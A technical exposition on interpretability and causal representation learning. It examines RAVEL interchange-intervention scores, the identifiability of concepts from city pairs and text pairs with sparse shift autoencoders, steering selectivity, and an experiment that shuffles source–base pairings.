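*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability methods, includes the RAVEL task for country, continent and language. It specifies a high-level model in which the text determines all three attributes and which one the prompt asks about, and the output is the value of that attribute. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences containing a city. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the patch should change,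 so a single interchange intervention accuracy covers both of RAVEL's tests.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) adds a baseline that makes these scores easier to interpret: a random subspace of the same size. The table gives accuracy on Llama-3.1 8B, a newer Meta model, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
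|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |
| Whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Muratore and Mathis | 64 (77) | 54 (63) | 60 (67) |
| Alignment search with a non-linear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

A patch with no effect passes every prompt on which the answer should stay the same, and these make up half the test. It also passes any other prompt on which the two cities share the attribute. If a random subspace has almost no effect, its score of 62 for continent implies that the cities shared a continent in about 24 per cent of the remaining prompts, and its score of 51 for country implies that they shared a country in about 2 per cent. This would explain why continent has the highest baseline, since the data include only six continents.

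Copying the whole vector does no better than copying a random subspace on continent and language, and it does worse when averaged over layers. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that this is expected because the task also requires the other attributes to stay the same.

*MIB* concludes that the attributes can be located and separated, though less clearly in Llama-3.1. The evidence is limited for country, where the best layer scored 64 against a random baseline of 51. The score also combines two tests, so a subspace could reach 64 either by never disturbing another attribute and changing the country correctly 28 per cent of the time, or by passing each test 64 per cent of the time.

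Muratore and Mathis's own method trains on the model's answers instead of the correct ones. The target is the model's answer for the source city on prompts about the chosen attribute, and its answer for the base city on all other prompts. Their method scored below distributed alignment search on all three attributes, in both Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-2. They attribute this to the model's answers being spread over many options. For continent, the model's most probable option was correct on only 43.8 per cent of prompts. They also write that accuracy follows the random subspace at every layer. That is hard to reconcile with their best score for continent in Gemma-2, which was 80, compared with 62 for the random subspace.

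*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores in the table. One team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search and raised the best score for country from 64 to 79. The simpler of the team's two variants did about as well as the more flexible one. Non-linear methods may separate attributes that no rotation can. But Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible mapping may learn the attribute itself instead of finding where the model represents it.

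### City pairs and the theorems on unknown interventions

Replacing the city in a prompt resembles an intervention with an unknown target, but city pairs do not meet the conditions under which Brehmer and colleagues can recover causal variables. Their result requires that each variable is sometimes the only target and that the noise for all other variables stays the same.

Some pairs of cities do differ in only one of the three attributes:

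| Cities | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin and Vienna | Different | Same | Same |
| Zurich and Geneva | Same | Same | Different |
| Moscow and Vladivostok | Same | Different | Same |

An investigator could collect such pairs, but they would be an unusual selection. Only a few countries, such as Russia, lie on two continents, so the continent rarely changes alone. Real cities also differ in ways the table leaves out, and none is identical to Berlin except for being in Austria. Moscow and Vladivostok are in the same country and on different continents, but Vladivostok is also much farther east, and any difference in the activations could come from its longitude, size or name.

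The attributes also depend on one another. Huang and colleagues note that country determines continent but not the reverse, apart from the exceptions above. Locatello and colleagues' theorem for image pairs assumes independent variables. Brehmer and colleagues allow one variable to cause another, but their theorem then depends on interventions that replace a single variable and let its effects follow. A city's name determines all its attributes. If the city's identity is a latent variable and the attributes are its effects, every city replacement targets that same variable and can change all the attributes. Under Li and colleagues' theorem, the city and its attributes would then form a single block. Joshi and colleagues write that recovering latent variables typically requires observations under several kinds of intervention on those variables, and thousands of city replacements may amount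 to only one kind.

The causal links between attributes also affect what the isolation test measures. In *MIB*'s high-level model, none of the three attributes influences another. Setting the country of Paris to Japan should therefore leave the continent as Europe and the language as French. If country instead causes continent, the same change should make the continent Asia.

Suppose a network retrieves a city's country and works out the continent from it a few layers later. A patch that changed only the country in the earlier layer would then change the continent too, and the benchmark would count this as a failure of isolation, just as if the patch had copied both attributes. A low isolation score can therefore mean either that the subspace is wrong or that the high-level model is missing a causal link.

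For country, multi-task alignment search already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8 of Llama2-7B, but its isolation score rose from 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates the attributes. But the same rise would occur if the network computed other attributes from the country between these layers, because a patch at layer 16 would come too late to affect them.

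The base and patched runs hold everything fixed except the copied subspace. As in the equality task, this is true whichever subspace the investigator copies, so the investigator can tell which one is right only from the labelled answers.

### Which pairs reveal the right direction

A network with two activations is enough to show which pairs are informative. Let attribute c₁ be written along the direction (1, 0) and c₂ along (0, 1), so that the state is h = (c₁, c₂). The output reads along (1, 1), which gives c₁ + c₂. To swap along a direction of unit length u, the investigator replaces the base state's component in that direction with the source's:

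h* = h_b + u[u · (h_s − h_b)].

The base is (1, 2), with output 3. The source has c₁ = 5, so moving only c₁ into the base should give 5 + 2 = 7. The table compares three swaps for different values of c₂ in the source.

| Source (c₁, c₂) | Expected output | Along (1, 0) | Along (1, 1)/√2 | Along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| (5, 7) | 7 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| (5, 6) | 7 | 7 | 11 | 7 |

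The source (5, 2) differs from the base only in c₁. Swapping along the diagonal turns the state into (3, 4), which gives the right output even though both attributes changed. More pairs that differ only in c₁ would not help, because for any such pair, a swap along u gives the right output exactly when (u₁ + u₂)u₁ = 1. Since u has unit length, this means u₂(u₁ − u₂) = 0, and the only solutions, apart from sign, are (1, 0) and the diagonal.

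The source (5, 7) rules out the diagonal because it also differs in c₂. A swap along the diagonal always returns the source's own output, here 5 + 7 = 12, because that direction carries everything the output depends on. When the source differs only in c₁, its output matches the expected one.

If both attributes always change by the same amount, the investigator cannot tell which one the swap copied. For example, the source (5, 6) raises each attribute by 4, so copying c₂ instead of c₁ gives the same output. The same problem would arise with cities if every change of country came with a matching change of language. Combining pairs that differ only in c₁ with any pair that also differs in c₂ leaves (1, 0) as the only solution.

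Pairs that differ in only one attribute help show where a model represents it, because the difference between their representations points along that attribute's direction. Testing a swap also requires pairs that differ in other attributes, to check whether the swap changes those too. Replacing one city with another produces many such pairs, so city pairs are more useful for testing a subspace than for recovering latent variables.

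### Written directions and swaps that work

Even with every possible pair, the right swap may not exist. If c₁ is still written along (1, 0) but c₂ is now written along (1, 1), the state is h = (c₁ + c₂, c₂). An output that reads along (1, 0) is again c₁ + c₂. Pairs that differ in one attribute reveal both directions, because changing only c₁ moves the state along (1, 0) and changing only c₂ moves it along (1, 1).

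With the same attribute values as before, the base (1, 2) has the state (3, 2) and the source (5, 7) has the state (12, 7). Moving c₁ alone should produce the state (7, 2) and the output 7.

| Swap along | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (12, 2) | 12 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (5, 0) | 5 |

The network writes c₁ along (1, 0), but the swap along that direction copies c₁ + c₂. Along (1, −1), the two contributions from c₂ cancel, so the swap copies a component that depends only on c₁. However, this swap changes the output by only half the required amount.

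No other direction works. A swap along u changes the output by

u₁²Δc₁ + u₁(u₁ + u₂)Δc₂,

where Δc₁ and Δc₂ are the differences between source and base. For this to equal Δc₁ in every pair, u₁² must be 1. Then u₂ is 0, and the change in c₂ affects the output in full. Swapping both dimensions copies the entire state, so that fails too.

The network represents the attributes separately, since c₁ is always the first activation minus the second. An edit that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 0) gives exactly (7, 2), but the swap cannot, because it reads and writes along the same direction. Finding where a network writes an attribute is therefore a different problem from finding a subspace where an orthogonal swap can change it.

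The results for cities show a similar gap between reading an attribute and changing it. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, a linear probe could read the continent of 96 per cent of new cities. Huang and colleagues also built a subspace for patching at layer 16 from the directions that such probes use. Copying it changed the continent as expected on only 21.0 per cent of prompts (the Cause score), with an isolation score of 89.4. Ordinary alignment search raised Cause to 86.4 per cent, but its isolation score was only 67.3. In the small example, the swap along the reading direction likewise isolates c₁ but changes it too little, while the swap along the writing direction changes c₁ fully but also changes c₂. A similar arrangement of attributes in Llama2-7B could explain the trade-off, though the example does not show that the model has one. Muratore and Mathis cite other work in which the directions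 that reveal a concept differed from those that change it.

If no subspace can pass both tests, the one training selects depends on the weight of each test. Huang and colleagues add the Cause loss to the average isolation loss. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead sets the weights by sampling five training pairs with a question about language for every one with a question about any of the other five attributes.

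An attribute also need not lie along one direction, although both small examples assume it does. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a model's activations into regions and describes each by its centre and the directions of variation around it. Using the centres alone, the method scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country on *MIB*'s version of the task. This suggests that the region an activation falls into carries much of the information about these attributes.

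Replacing the city in a prompt changes several attributes at once, as well as properties that nobody has listed. The patched run holds fixed the base prompt and everything outside the copied subspace. The investigator observes all the activations and the model's answers, and knows which word changed and the correct value of each listed attribute, but does not know which internal variables the replacement changed. Training on both tests finds a subspace that, when copied, changes one attribute with partial success, but it does not determine the axes inside that subspace or show where the network writes the attribute.

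## Text pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

A single pair of cities cannot show how much each attribute contributes to the change in the activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that many pairs can be enough, even if nobody knows what changed in any of them. The pairs must change different combinations of attributes.

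A text's concepts are the latent variables behind it. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" are paired views because they differ in opening adjective, colour and texture but share the same shape and object. The learner has no labels for any of these concepts.

### Why not change one concept at a time?

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change one property of its output, such as the language or tone. They usually compute it from pairs of prompts that differ only in that property, so that everything else cancels when they subtract one set of activations from the other.

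Text pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to write. Some single words form such pairs, such as "king" and "queen", but a longer text may refer to the same property in several places. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) points out that removing every reference often takes multiple edits. Language models make other errors when they do the editing. In *RATE* (2024), a model instructed to rewrite a question often answered it instead. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the model produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the task non-trivial even for human annotators and tests its own method on 27 existing pairs.

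Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because they learn features from single activation vectors. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training an autoencoder twice on the same data might yield different concepts. It defines an autoencoder as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same features and feature values, up to order and sign. This is weaker than recovering the true concepts, because every run could learn the same mixture of them.

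### Subtracting the two texts

Let c be the list of concept values behind the first text and c̃ the list behind the second. For each pair, the model draws a random set S of concepts that change, and the others keep their values. V is the set of concepts that change in some pairs. A concept outside V has the same value in both texts of every pair, though that value can differ between pairs.

The network turns the two texts into activation vectors z and z̃, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues take from the last token after the final layer. They assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, so that each column of the matrix A is the direction along which the network writes one concept. The difference between the two vectors is then

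δᶻ = z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c) = A_V δ_V,

where δ_V lists the changes in the concepts in V, and A_V contains only the columns for those concepts.

The subtraction cancels everything the two texts share. This is useful because a language model may represent more concepts than it has activations, which would make it impossible to calculate the concepts c from the activations z. δ_V can still be calculated from δᶻ if V is small enough.

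A sparse shift autoencoder takes these differences as its input. Its encoder r and decoder q are both linear apart from constant offsets:

r(δᶻ) = W_e(δᶻ − b_d) + b_e

q(u) = W_d u + b_d.

The encoder has one output for each concept in V. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error, E‖δᶻ − q(r(δᶻ))‖², while keeping the average number of non-zero encoder outputs at or below a limit β. Counting non-zero values does not work with gradient descent, so in practice the limit applies to the sum of the outputs' absolute values. The columns of W_d must then have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could meet any limit by shrinking its outputs and enlarging the columns to compensate.

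### From a linear mixture to single concepts

The theory rests on four assumptions:

1. The activations are linear in the concepts: z = Ac.
2. Different changes in the varying concepts produce different changes in the activations, which means that A_V is injective. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than activations.
3. The possible changes span every dimension of the space of varying concepts: span(Δ_V) = ℝ^|V|, where Δ_V is the set of values that δ_V can take.
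4. The changes are diverse. For every concept k in V, the sets S that leave out k must together contain all the other varying concepts: ⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V∖{k}. For any given S, the sizes of the changes must also have a continuous joint distribution.

The first proposition needs only the first three assumptions and does not limit the number of non-zero outputs. It proves recovery up to a linear map, meaning that the decoder's matrix equals A_V L for some invertible matrix L.

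In the proof, the encoder and decoder are matrices R and Q. An autoencoder that uses A_V as its decoder reconstructs every difference perfectly, so any optimal autoencoder must too. This gives A_V δ = QRA_V δ for every change δ. Because the changes span the whole space, A_V = QRA_V. RA_V is square and A_V is injective, so RA_V is invertible. Calling its inverse L gives Q = A_V L.

A linear mixture is not enough for steering. Column k of the decoder is the sum of the true concept directions weighted by the entries L₁ₖ, L₂ₖ and so on, so adding it to the activations may change every concept in V. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a different kind of data: one general dataset and others filtered by concept, such as images of dark red objects. It shows that n + 2 datasets are enough for n elementary concepts under mild conditions, but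 someone has to know which texts or images belong together.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use sparsity instead. Their second proposition adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of concepts that change. The decoder's matrix must then equal A_V DP, where D rescales the columns and P reorders them. Each column is the direction of a single concept, as in Ahuja and colleagues' work on sparse perturbations, but this method doesn't require the same fixed shifts throughout the data.

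The scale, including its sign, and the concept's name remain unknown. An investigator has to add each column to the activations separately and read the resulting text to find out what that column changes.

### Which combinations of changes are enough

Suppose there are three concepts and every pair changes exactly two of them, with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} equally common. No pair changes only one concept, but the diversity condition holds because, for each concept, one of the sets omits it and contains the other two.

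The table compares the true changes with the outputs of a rival encoder, which are δ₁ + δ₂, δ₂ and δ₃. The first output mixes two concepts.

| Concepts that change | True changes | Rival outputs | Non-zero true changes | Non-zero rival outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 0) | (5, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 2, 4) | (2, 2, 4) | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | (3, 0, 4) | (3, 0, 4) | 2 | 2 |

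Both descriptions allow perfect reconstruction, but the rival averages 7/3 non-zero outputs, above the limit of 2. The pairs that change concepts 2 and 3 rule it out, because its first output responds to concept 2 even though concept 1 stays fixed.

The general proof, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues take from earlier work by Lachapelle and others, follows the same logic. Because the encoder is invertible on these differences, each output can be matched with a different concept that influences it. Whenever that concept changes, the matching output is non-zero, since with continuous changes the contributions of several concepts almost never cancel exactly. At least as many outputs are therefore non-zero as there are concepts that change. To stay within the limit, an output must be zero in every pair where its own concept stays fixed. By the diversity condition, every other concept changes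 in at least some of those pairs, so the output can depend only on its own concept.

If the only sets are {1, 2} and {3}, the condition fails because concept 2 never changes while concept 1 stays fixed. The rival now has as many non-zero outputs as the truth, two for (5, 2, 0) and one for (0, 0, 4). Concept 3 can still be recovered separately, but concepts 1 and 2 are only block-identifiable.

The condition is equivalent to requiring that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second and others change the second but not the first. City names show why both kinds of pair can be necessary. Leaving aside countries on two continents, a change of continent always brings a change of country, but the country can change on its own. If both attributes are treated as numbers for simplicity, an encoder with the outputs "country + continent" and "continent" has as many non-zero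 outputs as the true description in every pair. In the matching decoder, the column for country is correct, but the column for continent is the true continent direction minus the country direction, so steering with it would change both attributes.

### Recovery scores on two language models

In simulations with known concepts, the method recovered the changes almost perfectly even when most concepts changed at once. The score is the average correlation between each concept and its matching encoder output, so 1 is perfect. With ten concepts, of which up to seven changed, the method scored 0.993 and a baseline that was also linear scored 0.769.

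Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues then tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-70M, a much smaller research model. They built four small datasets, mostly of single words:

- Language pairs translate household words from English into French.
- Gender pairs change masculine words into feminine ones, such as "hero" and "heroine".
- Gender-and-language pairs change one of these two concepts or both, in equal numbers.
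- Correlated pairs translate occupations between English and French or between English and German.

The other four datasets come from earlier work on truthful answers, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and gender in short biographies. The table gives recovery scores for the sparse shift autoencoder, a public sparse autoencoder trained on a large dataset (GemmaScope for Gemma, PythiaSAE for Pythia), and linear probes, which learn from concept labels.

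| Dataset | Gemma: shift | Gemma: public | Gemma: probe | Pythia: shift | Pythia: public | Pythia: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlated | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Truthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
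| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The new method's clearest advantage is on correlated concepts in Gemma, where it scored 0.90 and GemmaScope scored 0.58. On Pythia, the gap is only 0.01, far less than the variation between training runs, although the method did much better than sparse autoencoders trained from scratch. The method's lead on refusal in Gemma is equally small. Probes did better than the method on all four datasets from earlier work, in both models, often by a wide margin. On sycophancy in Pythia, the method scored lower than all the other autoencoders.

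These results provide little evidence about pairs that change several concepts at once. Each correlated pair changes only one of the two language contrasts. Among the datasets for which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues list the number of changes, only the gender and language dataset includes pairs with two changes, which make up a third of its pairs. On that dataset, the method's lead over GemmaScope was 0.05, about the same as on the two datasets with a single concept.

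To test transfer to new data, they learned a vector for the change from English to French on words for occupations and applied it to household words. The shift autoencoder's vector matched the true differences in activations better than the vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders, which did no better than simple baselines.

In another test, they added a gender vector to Gemma's last layer while it continued sentences about stereotypically male professions. The continuations switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with GemmaScope. For example, Gemma continued "The CEO of the tech startup announced" with "her resignation". They chose the vector using gender labels and counted only gendered words, so the count did not measure other changes. At the highest strength, one continuation about a physicist began in Japanese, with the word for "she".

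The number of encoder outputs also affects the results. The theory assumes one output per varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so the main experiments used as many outputs as activations. In a separate comparison, encoders with the correct number of outputs had recovery scores of 0.93 to 0.99, and encoders with more outputs had scores of 0.69 to 0.76. Three of the five datasets in that comparison have only one varying concept, so an encoder with one output had no other concept to mix with it. But the vectors from the larger encoders matched the true differences better. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues conclude that a higher recovery score does not always mean better steering.

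### Steering one concept without moving others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), who include two of the method's inventors, tested the selectivity of steering more directly in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences labeled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or fantasy). This let them control how often positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together.

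The shift autoencoder's recovery scores stayed steady as this correlation rose and were the best or close to the best among the autoencoders. Probes scored higher until the correlation reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues write that the theory predicts steady scores even at a correlation of 1. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the diversity condition, since two properties that always occur together also always change together. Mueller and colleagues also note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

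They then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. The selectivity score divides the effect on the target concept by the total effect on the other concepts. A score of 0.5 means the unintended effects add up to twice the intended one, though they may be spread over several concepts.

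| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A Top-K autoencoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of its largest outputs. It has no recovery guarantee comparable to the shift autoencoder's, but it was more selective in all four settings. If the shift autoencoder had recovered each concept's direction exactly, and the network's later layers had kept the concepts separate, steering should have affected little besides the target. The experiment cannot show which condition failed.

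### Random pairs of texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that investigators can get suitable pairs by drawing two texts at random from a dataset. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in their paper on causal claims in interpretability, also describe random pairing as the source of the variety the method requires. But the main experiments used contrastive pairs from existing benchmarks or pairs written for the purpose. Random pairing also raises several difficulties.

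If concepts vary continuously, two random texts will almost never have the same value for any of them, so every concept changes in every pair and the diversity condition fails. If a concept has only a few possible values, many pairs will share a value, but the sizes of the changes are no longer continuous. Random pairing can satisfy both parts of the condition for a concept that is absent from most texts and varies in degree where it is present, as sarcasm might.

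Even then, there may be too many concepts. Suppose 10,000 such concepts each occur in one text in a thousand. Two random texts would differ in only about 20 of them, which is sparse, but V would contain all 10,000. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues put the typical number of activations at around a thousand, so A_V could not be injective. Carefully chosen pairs avoid this by keeping most concepts fixed in every pair.

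The pairs that separate concepts may also be rare. In the three-concept example, suppose 97 per cent of pairs change all three concepts and each two-concept set accounts for 1 per cent. The true changes then average 2.97 non-zero values, and the rival's outputs average 2.98. The theorem still holds only because it sets the limit at exactly 2.97. In practice nobody knows the right limit. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues choose it by training from several random starting points and favouring settings where the results agree.

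### Discrete concepts and linear activations

Many concepts in language are discrete, such as grammatical tense and the language of a text. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues state that changes with finitely many possible values violate their fourth assumption, because contributions from different concepts can then cancel exactly.

Their own gender-and-language dataset illustrates the problem. They print four examples in which both concepts change: "Duc" to "Duchess", "Widow" to "Veuf", "Taureau" to "Cow" and "Hen" to "Coq". Each goes from a masculine French word to a feminine English one, or the reverse. If this is true of the whole dataset, and we code a change to feminine or to French as 1 and the reverse as −1, a rival encoder could output "gender + language" and "language".

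| What changes | True changes (gender, language) | Rival outputs | Non-zero true changes | Non-zero rival outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Language | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Both | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The three kinds of pair are equally common, so both descriptions have 4/3 non-zero values on average, and a limit on this number cannot distinguish them. In training, the method instead limits the sum of absolute values, which would favour the true description here if the two concept directions were perpendicular and equally long. But the proof is about the number of non-zero values, so it does not guarantee that training favours the true description.

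Linearity is also an approximation. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, where their method uses the order of tokens instead of pairs, but they acknowledge that the internal mechanisms of language models are non-linear. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use the final layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there. When they tried every layer of Llama-3.1 8B, steering vectors matched the true differences best at the last layer and almost as well around layers 13 to 15. The method may therefore be useful in middle layers, though a good match for particular pairs does not show that activations there are linear in the concepts.

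Even at the final layer, the activations may be linear in the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text, rather than in the concepts themselves. Liu and colleagues, who treat concepts as discrete, show that this linear relationship holds approximately in language models under certain conditions. The logarithms can vary continuously, which would help with the fourth assumption, but they can also change when the concept does not. For example, the natural logarithm of the probability that a text is French rises by about 4.6 when the probability goes from 1 to 99 per cent. It rises by the same amount when the probability goes from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, although both texts are clearly English. The changes in the activations would then not be sparse, even if only a few concepts had changed.

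### Recovered directions and what the network uses

If all the assumptions hold, the method recovers the directions along which a network's activations vary with each concept. This does not show that the network uses those directions. The autoencoder trains only on differences between activations, not on the network's output, so it would recover a concept's direction just as well if later layers did not use the concept.

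Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a concept can be decodable from a model's activations even if the model's computations don't depend on it. Comparing a steering vector with a true difference in activations does not test for this dependence, because both come from the same layer and the comparison doesn't involve running the rest of the network.

The experiment with gendered pronouns provides evidence about the output, since adding the vector changed the words that Gemma produced. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe such a result as finding a control handle on a concept. They argue that calling it an internal variable of the model requires more, such as evidence that the direction transfers to other data, affects little else, and combines as expected with other interventions. Steering at the last layer also can't show that earlier layers used gender in their computations, because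 the network only has to convert the last layer's activations into scores for the next token.

An interchange intervention at an earlier layer could test this, but a swap along the recovered direction may also change another concept, as in the two-attribute example above.

Each pair of texts differs in an unknown set of concepts, and the learner observes only the difference between the two activation vectors. If the activations are linear in the concepts and the changes are sparse, continuous and diverse enough, the learner can recover the direction of every concept that varies within pairs, up to reordering and rescaling. Concepts that always change together can be identified only as a group (they are "block-identifiable").

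## An experiment that shuffles which source goes with which base

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between two texts, so its results depend on which texts are paired. It is less obvious that pairing matters for an interchange intervention. Benchmarks usually list particular sources for each base, and investigators train on those pairs. Muratore and Mathis shuffled the sources in one such list to find out how much the pairing contributed. For the variable they tested, accuracy fell slightly or not at all.

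### A list of answers and a rule

The Programmable Semantic Interventions method searches for a subspace to copy, as distributed alignment search does, but it doesn't require a complete high-level model. The investigator only has to list the answers that the variable can produce and state a rule for how an intervention should change the answer.

In one example, the base prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown comes second, so the answer is C. The variable is the correct option's position in the prompt's own ordered list of labels. The source prompt asks a different question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, and its correct option comes fourth. If the copied subspace carries the position, the patched run should output A, the fourth label in the base prompt.

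Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and X, P and A 0.05 each. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.85, gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06) over X, C, P and A, which Muratore and Mathis call the reading. In this task, the patched run should have the source's reading. If that reading is (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80) over K, B, Q and D, the target for the patched run is the same four numbers over X, C, P and A.

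Training adjusts the subspace until the patched reading is close to the target.

Because the target comes from the network, the investigator doesn't need to know the correct answers. The choice of target matters when the network is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Google's Gemma-2-2B answered 79.7 per cent correctly. They then tested 111 new pairs in which Gemma had answered the source question wrongly. A subspace trained on Gemma's own readings transferred the wrong answer in 85.9 per cent of these pairs, compared with 72.1 per cent for one trained on the correct answers. The higher rate is better, because the patch is supposed to copy what the network computed even when that is wrong.

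### Keeping the prompts and changing the pairs

The main experiment used simple multiple-choice questions like the one about coconuts, and the variable was the position of the correct option. The subspace had 16 dimensions and was located at the last token in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark's list used 108 prompts as bases, and training took 544 updates.

Muratore and Mathis varied the pairing and the target separately. In the permuted version, they kept the same sources and used each base as often as before, but assigned each source to a random base. In another version, they drew sources from the 108 base prompts instead of the list's sources. In the last version, they paired prompts at random from all 383 eligible prompts. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, where they report it.

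| Sources | Trained on Gemma's readings | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 89.94 | 91.40 |
| Same sources, permuted | 89.87 | 90.06 |
| Drawn from the 108 base prompts | 84.24 | |
| Drawn from all 383 prompts | 90.84 | |

Permuting the sources lowered the score by 0.07 points when the target was Gemma's own reading and by 1.34 points when it was the correct answer. Drawing sources from the narrower pool lowered the score by 5.63 points compared with the permuted list. Random pairing over all 383 prompts scored within 0.56 points of full supervision, which used both the listed pairs and the correct answers.

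Three training runs at this site varied by about 0.9 points either way, and a single test pair accounted for about 0.8 points. The loss of 0.07 and the gap of 0.56 are therefore indistinguishable from zero. The loss of 1.34 is fewer than two test pairs, so the listed pairing may help slightly when the target is the correct answer, but three runs are too few to tell. The loss of 5.63 is about seven test pairs and more than six times the spread between runs.

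A shortage of combinations is unlikely to explain the narrow pool's low score. Its 108 prompts can form 108 × 107 = 11,556 ordered pairs, while the benchmark's list has only about 250 usable ones. If training drew new random pairs for every batch, as Muratore and Mathis describe for their runs in general, the narrow pool produced far more combinations than the list and still did worse. It had fewer distinct source prompts, which is the explanation they favour. But changing the pool also changed which prompts served as sources, so some of the loss could come from the prompts' content rather than their number.

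More sources probably help because they make chance correlations less likely. In a small pool, the position of the correct option may happen to correlate with another property of the prompts, such as a topic or a particular letter. A subspace that copies both the position and that property then scores as well in training as one that copies only the position. The same problem arose in the two-attribute example, where both attributes always rose by the same amount.

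In another comparison, Muratore and Mathis ran both methods for 768 updates. Distributed alignment search scored 91.70 with the benchmark's pairs, and their own method scored 90.24 with random pairs. A variant that also kept the total probability of the listed answers unchanged scored 92.00. They conclude that the methods perform equally well, which is reasonable given the spread between runs. They describe the two source pools as equal in size in the main text, but in the appendix they list 251 pairs for one method and 383 prompts for the other.

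### Shuffling paired views

The same shuffle would ruin most methods that learn from paired views. In the image pairs of Locatello and colleagues, the first and second images have the same distribution when taken separately, and only the joint distribution p(x₁, x₂) carries information about which variables stayed the same. Shuffling the second images makes the joint distribution p(x₁)p(x₂). The pairs are then no more informative than single images, and the variables can't be recovered from single images without further assumptions.

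Two pairs with two latent variables are enough to see the damage:

| First image | Its own second image | Second image after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 4) |
| (0, −2) | (0, 4) | (3, 2) |

Only one variable changes in each original pair. After the shuffle, both variables change in both pairs, so even the true axes no longer satisfy the rule that excluded the rotated axes.

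Gresele and colleagues use this contrast as the training signal. They train a classifier to tell matched views (x₁, x₂) from shuffled ones (x₁, x₂*), with no supervision beyond the matching. Each view on its own has the same distribution in both cases, so the classifier can succeed only by finding the underlying sources that matched views share.

Shuffling does less damage when the two observations come from different distributions, because each collection then contains information that the other lacks. With the data of Brehmer and colleagues, the learner could no longer rely on the noise staying the same except at the target, but it would still have one collection of states from before the interventions and another from after them.

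Sturma, Drton and colleagues (2023), in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning*, show what recovery from unpaired collections can require. Their motivating case is again cells that measurement destroys, so a laboratory photographs some and sequences others. They assume that the latent variables depend linearly on their causes and that each kind of measurement is a linear function of the latent variables. Linear independent component analysis can then recover the noise variables within each collection. The learner compares the shapes of these variables' distributions to find which ones the two collections share.

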